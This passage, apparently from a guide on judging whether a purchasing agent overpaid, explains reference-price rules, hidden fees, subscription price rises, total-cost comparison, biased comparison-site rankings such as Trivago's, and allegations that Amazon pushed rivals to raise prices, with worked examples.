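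The European Union has a more precise rule. A shop that announces a price reduction must state the lowest price it charged over at least the previous 30 days. The discount supermarket Aldi Süd printed this price in its leaflets but calculated its advertised percentage discounts from a more recent, higher price. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that shops must calculate the percentage from the 30-day low. Under this rule, the shop in the tablet example could not advertise $72 as a reduction, because it had charged $68 within the past 30 days.

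A price chart can easily show whether a shop followed the EU rule, but a shop can get around the rule by keeping a price high for a month. Australian courts recently dealt with a similar practice at Coles and Woolworths, which together sell nearly two-thirds of the country's groceries, according to Reuters' *Australian supermarket Woolworths misled consumers over discounts, court finds* (2026). Coles called its discounts "Down Down" and Woolworths used "Prices Dropped".

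Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, accused Coles of temporarily raising the prices of 245 products by at least 15%, then advertising a "discount" to a price no lower than the original (*Court finds that Coles misled customers over Down Down claims*). *Fed Court finds Coles misled customers with fake discounts*, from The Daily Aus, gives the example of a packet of Strepsils lozenges that cost A$5.50 for about two years, then A$7, and a month later was sold as "Down Down" at A$6. The buyer paid 14% less than the A$7 price but 9% more than the long-standing price.

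On May 14, 2026, Justice Michael O'Bryan found 13 of 14 sample price tickets from Coles misleading. In the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2026), O'Bryan accepts much of Coles' defense. Suppliers had raised their prices, Coles had good commercial reasons for its own increases, and customers bought the products in normal quantities at the higher price. But Coles had typically charged the higher price for four weeks or less, and O'Bryan decided that it had to charge that price for at least 12 weeks for the discount to be genuine. Coles' own policy had set the same minimum until March 2022, when Coles relaxed it under pressure from its closest competitor. The other ticket, for dog food, was not misleading because it didn't show a "was" price.

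The Australian test is therefore stricter than the EU rule in one respect. If Coles had kept its prices high for a few more days, its discounts could have met the EU's 30-day rule, but the higher prices would still have lasted well under 12 weeks.

O'Bryan ruled against Woolworths on December 4, 2026, over all 12 products the court examined. Fels (2026) writes in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* that Woolworths had typically raised its prices for only three or four weeks before "dropping" them. Fels, a former head of the ACCC, concludes that a discount claim can be literally true and still mislead. The court will set penalties for Woolworths and Coles in 2027, and Fels thinks each could have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither had decided by December 4 whether to appeal. SBS reported that Coles, after its own defeat, asked for clear guidance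 on how long a shop must charge a price before advertising a discount from it.

The 12-week minimum may not suit online shops. O'Bryan based it partly on how rarely supermarkets change the prices of packaged groceries, and the catchwords of the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026) also refer to this price stability. The tablet in the earlier example had four prices in 90 days and never kept one for more than 50 days in a row. None of them would pass a 12-week test as a "was" price, although an agent could still report the median.

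## Ticket fees, subscriptions and member prices: comparing total cost

An offer can also look cheap because the first price shown leaves out part of what the buyer will pay. On May 14, 2025, the ticket resale site StubHub advertised seats for a football game between the Philadelphia Eagles and the Dallas Cowboys at $236 each. At checkout it added a $59 fee and $24 in tax, so each seat cost $319. An agent that chose this seat over an equally good one at $260 with no fee would have wasted money.

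The missing fee can also make a good purchase look bad. Suppose the agent paid $319 and nobody could have bought the seat for less. A user who compares the payment with a screenshot of the $236 listing will see an $83 gap that is entirely benchmark error.

The remedy is to compare total cost, which is everything the buyer pays after discounts, including fees, shipping, tax and a share of any membership. Most of these amounts are on the receipt, but a few depend on judgment and can change which of two offers was cheaper.

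### The StubHub experiment

StubHub had tested the effect of showing fees late ten years earlier. From January 2014, it showed buyers the full price from the first page. Between August 19 and 31, 2015, it kept doing this for a random half of its US visitors, while the other half saw only the seller's price until checkout. The fee was about 15% of the ticket price. Both groups would have paid the same total for the same seat.

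*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzed results for several million visitors. Those who saw the fee late spent about 21% more overall than those who saw full prices. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and the buyers among them spent 5.4% more than buyers who had seen full prices.

The higher spending per buyer matters most for price checks. Someone willing to spend $100 may pick a seat listed at $100 and then find at checkout that it costs $115. To stay within budget, they would have to go back and find a seat listed at about $87. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee visitors went back to look for another seat. As a group, the late-fee buyers were also more likely to buy seats in the first four rows.

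An after-the-fact price check would miss this. If $115 was the lowest price for that seat, the measured overpayment is zero, even though the buyer would have chosen a cheaper seat had they seen the fee earlier. The 5.4% probably understates the effect, because showing fees late also attracts extra buyers, who tend to choose cheaper seats and so lower the average. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people buying more expensive tickets.

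Surprise explains part of the result. Visitors shown the fee late were 19% more likely to click on a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached the final page. Surprise can't explain all of it, because visitors who had been to the site at least ten times, and so had the chance to learn about the fee, still spent 15% more when it came late. StubHub moved everyone to late fees on September 1, and over the next three months buyers who had already encountered them in the experiment spent as much as those who had not. Many buyers apparently don't work out the fee for each seat, even when they expect one.

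The 21% figure may overstate how much showing fees late increases spending across the market. Rival sites were hiding their fees at the time, so some visitors who saw StubHub's full prices may have left to buy elsewhere. They would appear in StubHub's data as lost sales even if they spent just as much on another site.

In an earlier experiment in 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those games, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some may also have switched to games that only looked cheaper.

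A purchasing agent that sorts seats by the first price it sees would make the same mistake as StubHub's visitors. It could avoid this by taking each suitable seat to checkout and then ranking them by total price, which few people have the patience to do.

### Laws on showing the full price

StubHub gave up full pricing in August 2015 because its competitors were still hiding their fees, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). Since May 12, 2025, the FTC's Fees Rule has required all sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total, including all mandatory fees, wherever they show a price.

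StubHub had publicly supported the rule, but the FTC alleges that it planned to comply in stages over two days and to leave National Football League tickets until last. StubHub expected the league's schedule release on May 14 to bring some of its heaviest traffic. In an internal review that June, StubHub predicted that it would generally lose sales after switching to full prices because "Lowest lead-in price wins."

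The agency sent StubHub a warning letter on May 14, 2025, and StubHub fixed its displays by the next day, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million in refunds to people who had bought tickets from May 12 to 14, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price of tickets* (2026). For these buyers, a price check in 2025 would show a higher total cost than one made after the refund.

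A "total" price can omit some charges. The FTC says the Cowboys ticket cost 25% more than advertised, counting the $59 fee but not the tax. With tax, the buyer paid 35% more than advertised.

The rule also covers the mandatory daily charge that some hotels call a resort fee. A room at $150 a night with a $40 resort fee costs more than a room at $180 without one, but it used to come first in a list sorted by room rate. If the hotel collects the fee at the front desk, the booking receipt can understate what the guest paid. The rule may also distort price histories. If a tracker recorded $150 before May 2025 and $190 afterward, its chart would show a 27% increase even though guests paid the same total.

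California's SB 478, in force since July 2024, covers most consumer goods and services. Sellers must include mandatory fees in the advertised price but can leave out taxes and reasonable shipping charges, so an online shop can comply and still add $8 for delivery at checkout. Restaurants won an exemption shortly before the law took effect and can add a service charge if they disclose it clearly.

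Neither law limits the size of a fee, so a seller can move the fee into the advertised price. Sellers also change their listings depending on how a site displays fees. After StubHub switched to showing fees only at checkout in 2015, Blake and colleagues found that ticket holders listed relatively more front-row seats. The share of listings with round base prices, such as $100.00, rose by about five percentage points, presumably because buyers now saw the base price first. Full-price rules might reverse these changes, but the experiment didn't test that.

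### Herman v. Amazon

A subscription buyer can know the full cost of the first order without knowing what later orders will cost. Amazon's Subscribe & Save program delivers products at regular intervals for 5% to 15% off. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners estimated that about 25% of Amazon's US customers use it, according to Slashdot's *New Lawsuit Against Amazon*.

Aaron and Leah Herman, a married couple from Pennsylvania, subscribed to a Lavazza ground coffee in February 2024. They sued Amazon on May 15, 2026, and want to represent everyone in the US who bought through the program. In the Hermans' *Class Action Complaint*, their lawyers list four orders, each with 15% off:

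| Order date in 2024 | Price before discount | Price the Hermans paid |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | $19.53 | $16.60 |
| April 11 | $20.05 | $17.04 |
| July 26 | $25.00 | $21.25 |
| October 20 | $33.75 | $28.69 |

The discount stayed the same, but Amazon applied it to a rising price. Amazon's terms allow it to change a subscription price "at any time for any reason". The lawyers allege that Amazon sets low first prices to attract subscribers, then raises them. They say the October increase was 38% before the discount and 33% after it, but their own dollar amounts give 35% in both cases.

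Amazon emailed the Hermans about the October price at 8:54 p.m. on the last day they could change the order. That same day they bought the same coffee from another seller on Amazon for $25.90. If $25.90 included delivery and was the lowest price available, the increase since July splits into overpayment and benchmark error:

28.69 - 21.25 = (28.69 - 25.90) + (25.90 - 21.25)

7.44 = 2.79 + 4.65

The Hermans overpaid by $2.79. The other $4.65 is benchmark error, because they could no longer get the coffee at July's price. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that Amazon overcharged them. The cheaper offer on the same day is better evidence, and it may also help them in court. Montes, the Aéropostale customer, sued under the same Washington law, but the case failed for lack of an economic loss. The Hermans, however, can point to a lower price for an identical product.

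The lawyers make the stronger allegation that subscribers often pay more than the same seller charges new subscribers at the time. If so, a subscriber could save money by canceling and signing up again. Such a price difference would be clear evidence of overpayment, since the product and seller are the same, but the lawyers give no example with prices. On its website, their firm, Stritmatter Law, says only that recurring orders "sometimes" cost more than the seller's current price.

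Amazon responded that subscribers receive an email showing price changes before each order and can skip or cancel it at any time, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon hit with class-action lawsuit alleging Subscribe & Save program lured customers* (2026). This defense is reasonable if the email arrives a few days ahead, but much weaker if it arrives on the evening of the deadline.

Checking only the first order would have made the subscription look cheaper than it was. The four orders cost $83.58, an average of about $20.90, which is 26% more than the first order. An agent that sets up a subscription should therefore compare prices before each delivery. Several Slashdot commenters wanted Amazon to cancel an order if its price went above a set limit, which is how Auto-buy's target price already works.

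### A procedure for comparing total cost

To compare two purchases, the user can add up the same items for each:

| Item | On the receipt | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Item price | Yes | Only if the item came in a bundle |
| Mandatory fees | Usually | Whether the seller collects any of them later, as with some resort fees |
| Shipping | Yes | How to divide it if several items shipped together |
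| Tax | Usually | Whether the other offer's price includes it |
| Discounts received | Those taken off at checkout | The value of points, store credit or cash back that arrives later |
| Share of a membership fee | No | Whether to count it, and how many orders to divide it among |
| Expected return cost | No | The chance of a return and what it would cost |
| Quantity, for the price per unit | Usually | Whether the user will use all of it |

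The total cost is the item price plus fees, shipping, tax, a share of any membership fee and the expected cost of returns, minus discounts. Dividing the total by the quantity gives the cost per unit. A discount counts only if the user received it, so a coupon that the agent failed to apply doesn't reduce the total.

The expected return cost is the chance of a return multiplied by the cost of making one. If buyers return one pair of shoes in five and return postage is $10, the expected cost is $2. A check on whether the agent chose well given what it knew at the time should include this expected cost. Once the user has decided to keep the shoes, the actual return cost is zero.

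The price per unit matters when pack sizes differ. Twelve yogurts for $9 cost 75 cents each, compared with 90 cents each for six at $5.40. But if the user throws away four of the twelve, the eight they eat cost about $1.13 each.

The other offer is usually harder to price than the agent's purchase because the user has no receipt for it. They may have to go through its checkout, up to the point of payment, to find the fees, shipping and tax, and the offer may have changed by then. An agent could make a later check much easier by saving the total cost of each offer it rejected.

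### Dividing a bundle discount

Suppose a shop sells a printer for $100 and a set of ink cartridges for $40, or both together for $119. The bundle saves $21, but the receipt may not show how much of that discount applies to the printer. One common method divides the discount in proportion to the separate prices. The printer accounts for 100/140 of the combined separate prices, so it gets $15 of the discount and costs $85. The ink gets the other $6 and costs $34.

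Another method is to calculate how much the printer added to the bill. It added $79 if the user was going to buy the ink for $40 anyway, but it effectively cost $119 if the user had no use for the ink.

Suppose another shop sells the same printer for $82. The same receipt can then mean that the agent overpaid by $3 (under the proportional method), saved $3 (if the user needed the ink anyway) or overpaid by $37 (if the user didn't want the ink).

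The user can avoid this choice by comparing the total cost of everything they wanted. Someone who needed both items would have paid $82 + $40 = $122 by buying the printer at the other shop, so the $119 bundle was cheaper. Someone who needed only the printer would have spent less by buying it there for $82. The proportional method is useful for accounting or estimating a partial refund, but using it to choose between offers can lead to the wrong choice.

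Canceling one subscription can raise the price of others. A Slashdot commenter says that the higher Subscribe & Save discounts require several deliveries in the same month. If canceling a coffee subscription lowers the discount on detergent and pet food, the coffee's real cost is less than its price on the bill. To find that cost, the user would need to compare the whole month's bill with and without the coffee.

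### Whether a membership already paid for counts

Amazon Prime costs $139 a year, according to Weisend's *Amazon sued over Subscribe & Save feature*. Suppose a user has a membership at that price and makes 40 orders a year, which works out to about $3.48 per order. The user's agent can buy the same pack of four air filters from the membership shop or from another shop, and neither charges an extra fee. The membership shop offers free returns, while a return to the other shop costs $8 and has a 5% chance of being necessary.

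| | Membership shop | Other shop |
|---|---|---|
| Item price | $40.00 | $35.00 |
| Discount received | -$4.00 | $0 |
| Shipping | $0 | $2.50 |
| Tax | $3.60 | $3.50 |
| Receipt total | $39.60 | $41.00 |
| Expected return cost | $0 | $0.40 |
| **Total without membership share** | **$39.60** | **$41.40** |
| Membership share | $3.48 | $0 |
| **Total with membership share** | **$43.08** | **$41.40** |

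The membership shop is $1.80 cheaper if the fee doesn't count. Including the purchase's $3.48 share of the fee makes it $1.68 more expensive. The size of that share is also debatable. If the user considers half the fee a payment for streaming video, the share drops to $1.74 and the membership shop is six cents cheaper.

For a single order, the fee shouldn't count if the user has already paid it and can't get it back. The user will have spent the $139 whichever shop the agent picks, so the agent should choose the membership shop. The fee does count when the user decides whether to renew. Suppose all 40 orders resemble this one and the user doesn't value the other benefits:

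- Keeping the membership and using that shop costs $1,723 a year.
- Canceling the membership and using the other shop costs $1,656.
- Keeping the membership but using the other shop costs $1,795.

An agent that adds a share of the membership fee to every order would produce the most expensive result, because it would avoid the membership shop while the user kept paying the fee. It would do better to ignore the fee when comparing prices for each order and tell the user before renewal that canceling would save $67 a year. At $1.80 per order, the savings cover the fee only after 78 orders.

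If the agent buys a membership to get a lower price, the user should count the full fee toward the cost of the purchase unless they expect to use the membership again. The same applies to a free trial that turns into a paid membership. In 2025 Amazon, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked customers into joining Prime. A user who discovers an unwanted membership should check whether they can still cancel it or get a refund before treating the fee as money already spent.

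Membership also doesn't guarantee free delivery. Amazon began charging Prime members $9.95 for Whole Foods grocery deliveries, which had initially been free. A member sued over Amazon's "free delivery" advertising, but a federal judge dismissed the case, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Amazon In False Advertising Fight*. A price check should therefore use the delivery charge on the receipt, whatever the membership is supposed to include.

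### Supermarket loyalty prices

Many supermarkets reserve their lower prices for members of a free loyalty program. If the user belonged to the program or could have joined on the spot, the member price can be the counterfactual price. If members pay $4 and the agent pays $5 because it didn't use the user's loyalty card, it has overpaid by $1. Joining may still require the user to share personal data, which a receipt doesn't show.

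The non-member price acts as a reference price, so a shop could inflate it like any other. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined about 50,000 grocery products with loyalty prices and reported in November 2024 that 92% offered a genuine saving on the usual price.

This is good evidence that inflated non-member prices were uncommon at the supermarkets the regulator studied. But the 92% figure comes from comparing each loyalty price with the same shop's usual price. The regulator also found that loyalty prices were not always the cheapest, so a member could make a genuine saving and still pay more than at another supermarket.

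## Trivago, Amazon and Levi's: comparison prices that are not independent

A user who doesn't trust a shop's own "usual" price can look at what other sellers charge. This works well if the other prices are independent, but they may not be. A comparison site may highlight or omit offers depending on what sellers pay it, as the hotel site Trivago did in Australia. A shop may also influence what its rivals charge, as California accuses Amazon of doing.

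### How comparison sites earn money

Most comparison sites are free for shoppers and charge the sellers. Trivago charges a booking site each time a user clicks through to it, whether or not the user books a room. Other sites, including the main UK insurance comparison sites, take a commission on each sale, and so do some savings tools that work at the checkout.

Under either system, the comparison site can earn more from a more expensive offer. Suppose two booking sites sell the same hotel room. The first charges $210 and pays the comparison site $2.00 per click, while the second charges $200 and pays $0.80. If 10% of users would click on the first offer and 12% on the second, the comparison site earns 20 cents each time it displays the first and about 10 cents each time it displays the second, so it has a reason to promote the $210 offer.

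Payment can affect which offers a site lists first and which it lists at all. Users can get around a biased ranking by reading the whole list, but they won't find offers that the site left out.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago told Australians in television advertisements that it made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type and three others in smaller type. Users had to click "More Deals" to see the rest. Between December 2016 and September 2019, about 93% of clicks through to booking sites were on the green offer.

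The ACCC, the regulator in the Coles and Woolworths cases, sued Trivago in 2018. The trial judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (Moshinsky, 2020), describes how Trivago's ranking software scored each offer and put the highest-scoring one in green. The inputs that mattered most were the room price, the booking site's payment per click and a multiplier that adjusted the payment. Trivago had told booking sites that the multiplier reflected the quality of their web pages, but it called none of its staff to testify to this. The software did not take into account breakfast, free cancellation or anything else about the room itself.

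Trivago also removed any offer whose booking site paid less than a minimum amount per click, and any offer that it expected to bring in too little revenue. The minimum payment is confidential.

Each side hired a computer science expert, and the two analyzed Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. They agreed that the green offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The table shows how far it was from the cheapest.

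| Green offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% more | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% more | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% more | 9.4% |
| More than 10% more | 11.3% |

In most listings the difference was small, and a user might have accepted it to save time. But in about one listing in nine, the green offer cost more than 10% above the cheapest. In 95.9% of the cases where the green offer was not the cheapest, its booking site was paying Trivago more per click than the site with the cheapest offer.

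### Whether price or payment decided the ranking

The experts disagreed about which input mattered more. Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained a statistical model to predict which offer would be green. In this model, payment per click had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and price about 1%. Parkes, for Trivago, changed the inputs one at a time and recorded how often the winner changed. By this method, price had an importance of 46% to 60%, and payment per click 34% to 45%.

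Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. A booking site that charged much more than the others had little chance of winning, so most serious contenders charged nearly the same price, and the payment usually determined which of them won. Parkes compared this to a neighborhood where all apartments rent for about the same amount. Natural light might seem to matter more to renters than price does, but only because nobody visits an overpriced apartment.

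The judge, Moshinsky, did not choose between the two methods. He doubted that payment was only a "tie-breaker" when the prices were far apart, and pointed out that payment was the second most important factor even in Parkes's analysis.

Parkes also argued that payments could help users. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its visitors book, and more may book because its offers are better. Parkes checked 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. In 87% of them, the two offers differed in something other than price, such as breakfast or free cancellation, and the statistically significant differences favored the green offer.

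This argument is reasonable, and it applies to price checks too. If the agent pays $10 more for a room that the user can cancel, it hasn't necessarily overpaid, because the cheaper room comes on different terms. But the judge did not accept that the argument excused Trivago. Nobody had shown how booking sites decided what to pay, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. The comparison also left out the offers that Trivago had removed.

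Trivago also misled users with the higher price it displayed in red, at first crossed out, above the green offer. That price was sometimes for a better category of room. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group, investigated the site in 2018 and found that only 13% of its comparisons were like-for-like, according to *Trivago's price tactics breach fair trading laws*. In one case, Trivago compared a standard room at $183 a night with a one-bedroom apartment at $489.

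### The A$44.7 million penalty

Trivago lost an appeal in November 2020 (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*). In April 2022, the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million.

The penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (Moshinsky, 2022), includes an estimate of what biased ranking cost users. Users clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The two sides estimated that people who booked after such a click paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or A$30 million after allowing for cancellations. Trivago's data didn't record room types or extras, so some of the extra money may have bought better terms.

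Trivago earned at least A$53 million more from those clicks than if users had clicked on the cheapest offers. Its extra revenue was larger than the customers' loss because booking sites paid for every click, while only about 3% of clicks led to a booking. At that rate, 57 million clicks would have produced about 1.7 million bookings, so the average customer paid roughly A$22 extra before cancellations.

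Trivago argued that it had gained very little. At its Australian profit margin of 3.25%, the profit on A$53 million would be about A$1.7 million. Moshinsky replied that Trivago had spent about three-quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising, which brought in more users, so the extra revenue was itself a benefit. There was no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone.

The court also banned Trivago for five years from presenting its top offer as the cheapest, or as better in some other way, when it is not. Trivago can still consider payments when ranking offers if it doesn't mislead users about what the top position means.

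Trivago's ownership is another reason for caution. Trivago belongs to the Expedia Group, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, and Expedia's booking sites are among those Trivago compares.

### Checking a hotel booking against a comparison site

Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $210. The user looks up the hotel on a comparison site that works the way Trivago's did and sees a $220 offer in green. The site's full list includes an offer of $200. The hotel's own website charges $190, the lowest price available, but the hotel doesn't pay enough per click for this offer to appear there. All the offers are for the same room on the same terms.

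If the user takes the green offer as the benchmark, the measured gap splits into overpayment and benchmark error as follows:

210 - 220 = (210 - 190) + (190 - 220)

-10 = 20 - 30

The agent seems to have saved $10 but overpaid by $20. If the user opens the full list and takes the cheapest offer there, the result is closer to the truth:

210 - 200 = (210 - 190) + (190 - 200)

10 = 20 - 10

The user now sees half of the overpayment. To find the other half, they would have to visit the hotel's website.

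A comparison site can also show a wrong price for technical reasons. Trivago receives too many prices to update them all continuously, so it displayed some that were up to four hours old. When a user clicked through and found a different price, the payments weren't necessarily the cause.

### Whether comparison sites lower prices

Comparison sites have a good reason to charge sellers. Collecting prices from hundreds of companies costs money, and few shoppers would pay for it. Even Trivago's biased ranking may have helped many users, since the green offer was below the average of the hotel's offers in about 86.5% of listings. Someone who clicked it without looking further probably did better, on the whole, than someone who picked a booking site at random.

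But a site could fund itself without selling its top position, by charging every seller the same amount per click and ranking the offers by price. It might earn less that way, and a uniform fee high enough to fund the site could drive away small hotels.

Sellers may also pass the fees on to customers. David Ronayne modeled this in *Price Comparison Websites* (2021). A comparison site makes sellers compete harder, which lowers prices, but its fees raise the cost of each sale. In Ronayne's model, introducing a comparison site can leave all customers paying more, including those who never use it.

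Suppose an insurer spends £300 to provide a policy and adds a margin of £50, so the customer pays £350. A comparison site then forces the insurer to cut its margin to £20 but charges it £45 per sale, so the price rises to £365. If the insurer charges the same on its own website, people who buy there pay £365 too. With a fee of £15, the price would have fallen to £335. The price rises only if the fee is larger than the cut in the margin.

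Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee found evidence that comparison sites can also lower prices. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (2002), they estimated that the growth of online comparison reduced the price of US term life insurance by 8% to 15% in the 1990s. The finding shows that competition can have a large effect, but it doesn't refute Ronayne's model, because those early sites operated in a different market from today's.

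A price check can't settle the question for a particular purchase. If every insurer adds a similar commission to its price, an agent can find the cheapest policy and the check will show no overpayment, even though the user may be paying £15 more than if the comparison site didn't exist.

### Coverage rules in the UK

UK comparison sites have no general duty to cover the whole market, and some companies have chosen to stay off them. The insurer Direct Line kept its main brand off comparison sites for many years, so even a user who read every car insurance quote on several sites would have missed its price.

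Energy was an exception, because the voluntary code run by Ofgem, the energy regulator, used to require comparison sites to cover the whole market, including tariffs that paid them no commission. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended dropping the requirement, reasoning that sites had less incentive to negotiate good deals with suppliers who could get listed for free. Ofgem later relaxed the rule. The change may have encouraged sites to compete for exclusive offers, but it also made a single site a less reliable benchmark.

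Comparison sites can also restrict prices elsewhere through price parity clauses, which are contract terms that stop a seller from charging less through another channel. In 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority fined the comparison site ComparetheMarket £17.9 million over clauses that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival comparison sites. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2022 because the regulator had not proved that the clauses harmed competition. When such a clause applies, a user who checks the same insurer on a second site learns very little, because the insurer has agreed not to charge less there.

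### Comparison services inside AI assistants

Several comparison services now work inside AI assistants. Anthropic's *Trivago* page describes a connector that lets the company's assistant, Claude, search for hotels and get prices from several booking sites. Trivago offers the same search to other AI agents.

In February 2026, MoneySuperMarket launched a ChatGPT app in the UK that searches over 150 providers, according to Sharecast News' *MoneySuperMarket launches ChatGPT app* (2026). It compares car insurance, broadband and banking deals, and new users can get a car insurance estimate by answering as few as five questions (Gammell, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket launches UK ChatGPT app*). Its rival Go.Compare has a ChatGPT app for car, van and home insurance (FF News, 2026, *Go.Compare Launches ChatGPT App to Help Consumers Find a Great Deal*). The shopping comparison site idealo has brought a catalog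 of 201 million offers to ChatGPT, according to charon's *Shopping 3.0* (2026).

An AI assistant can reduce the ranking problem. Large green type shouldn't influence software that reads prices as data, and the assistant can quickly sort a long list. But this helps only if the comparison service sends it the whole list. If the service sends one offer per hotel, the assistant gets only the offer that the service ranked first. Even with the whole list, it can't see sellers that the service excluded. It is unclear how much payments affect the offers that these services send to assistants.

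The savings these services advertise may also be higher than their customers' average. MoneySuperMarket says half of the customers who switched energy supplier through it in March 2026 saved an average of £278, according to FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app*. If these were the customers who saved the most, the average for everyone who switched would be lower.

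A user should also check a purchase with a different service from the one the agent used. If an agent buys the cheapest policy on MoneySuperMarket and the user searches the same site an hour later, the lowest price will probably be the same, even if other companies were charging less.

### How Amazon chooses which offer to feature

Several sellers may offer the same product on Amazon, but only one offer at a time, called the Featured Offer or Buy Box, gets the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. As the price threshold in Keepa's records suggests, an offer can lose the buttons if it costs more than other retailers charge. Shoppers can then buy the product only by opening a list of sellers, which many won't do.

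The rule can help shoppers. A customer may take a prominent "Buy Now" button as a sign of a reasonable price, so Amazon has good reason not to put one beside an offer that is cheaper at Walmart. Sellers may also lower their Amazon prices to avoid losing the button.

But a seller can also respond by raising its prices elsewhere. Suppose a lamp maker needs to receive $70 per lamp. Amazon takes 30% of the price in fees, so the lamp maker charges $100 there. Selling through its own website costs $8 per lamp, so it could charge $78. If it does, Amazon may remove the buttons from the $100 offer. Lowering the Amazon price to $78 would leave the lamp maker with $54.60, so it raises the price on its own website to $100.

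An agent that buys the lamp for $100 has not overpaid, because nobody sells it for less. The benchmark error is also zero, because the user could have paid the price on the other website. The price check is accurate, but the user still pays $22 more than they might have without Amazon's rule.

### California v. Amazon

California sued Amazon in September 2022 under the state's antitrust and unfair competition laws. The state claims that Amazon makes merchants agree not to charge less on other sites, sometimes including their own, and that merchants who break the agreement can lose the Buy Box or have to compensate Amazon (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon*, 2026). These claims have not yet gone to trial.

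In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the court for a preliminary injunction against what the state calls price fixing. The request covers only products that Amazon buys from suppliers and resells, so it doesn't cover independent sellers such as the lamp maker.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) explains why a supplier might care what another shop charges. Amazon often matches lower prices at rival shops, which reduces its profit. Some suppliers have guaranteed Amazon a minimum margin, so they have to make up any shortfall. For example, if Amazon buys a product for $18 with a guaranteed margin of $10 and cuts its price to $25 to match a rival, the supplier owes it $3. The supplier can avoid the payment by getting the rival to raise its price.

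The state alleges that Amazon and its suppliers used three methods to raise prices:

- Amazon and a rival were matching each other's low price, and one of them agreed to raise its price or make the product temporarily unavailable so that the other could follow.
- A rival with a lower price raised it at Amazon's request, passed on by the supplier, and Amazon then matched the higher price.
- The supplier withdrew the product from the cheaper shop, and Amazon raised its price.

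The first public version of the request had the names and prices blacked out, but the state released a largely complete version on April 20, 2026. One example concerns Levi's khaki trousers. According to the California Attorney General's *Naming Names* (2026), Amazon sent Levi's links to trousers selling for between $25.47 and $26.99 on Walmart's website and said it hoped for a solution within a few days. Levi's replied a day later that Walmart had agreed to raise the price to $29.99 immediately. Amazon confirmed that it was now charging $29.99 too. Courthouse News' *California AG says Amazon strong-armed competitors into driving up prices* adds that Levi's described Walmart's change as "a test for the best interest of the marketplace".

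In another example, Amazon told the drug company Allergan that it had temporarily suppressed its offer for some eye drops because of a price match at $13.59. Allergan replied with a screenshot showing that Walmart was now charging $16.99, and Amazon restored the offer at that price. An agent told to buy the drops for $15 or less might have found no offer to accept while Amazon's was suppressed, and the restored offer would have been too expensive.

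An Amazon spokesperson called the state's request "a transparent attempt to distract from the weakness of its case" and said that Amazon is consistently identified as America's lowest-priced online retailer, according to Newsday. Even if that is true, it doesn't rebut the allegation. If Amazon persuaded its rivals to raise their prices, it could charge more than it otherwise would have and still have the lowest prices in the country. Walmart, which is not a defendant, declined to comment on the case but said it always works to keep prices low.

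### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether Amazon fixed prices. In April 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman refused to decide before trial that Amazon's rules for the Featured Offer are lawful. Bonta called this a victory, and it was a setback for an important part of Amazon's defense, but the judge did not find that Amazon broke the law.

The state then lost its request for an injunction. At a hearing on August 27, Schulman was skeptical because the state had relied on evidence from 2023 (Godoy 2026, *Judge likely to deny California’s bid to stop Amazon’s alleged price fixing*). In the final order, Schulman decided the state had not shown that an injunction was necessary to prevent impending injury (MLex, *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says*). The judge also criticized the "last-minute request" and found that the state had not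 shown the conduct was continuing (Law360, *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*). The order does not settle what happened to the price of the trousers or whether it was illegal.

The trial was due to begin on January 19, 2027, but the judge has since called a January start unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Amazon is scheduled for trial in late March, and Amazon and the agency disagree about whether that date should also move.

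A group of shoppers is also suing Amazon in Seattle, claiming that its pricing policies made them pay more for products from independent sellers on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge partly granted their request to sue on behalf of a larger class. The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon is liable. If the shoppers are right, prices on those marketplaces were poor benchmarks for an Amazon purchase, because Amazon's own policies had raised them.

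### The same check on two days

The Levi's prices show how much the timing of a check can matter. Suppose an agent bought a pair for $29.99 on the day Amazon sent the links, while Walmart was selling the same trousers for $25.47 with the same delivery and returns, and nobody was charging less than Walmart.

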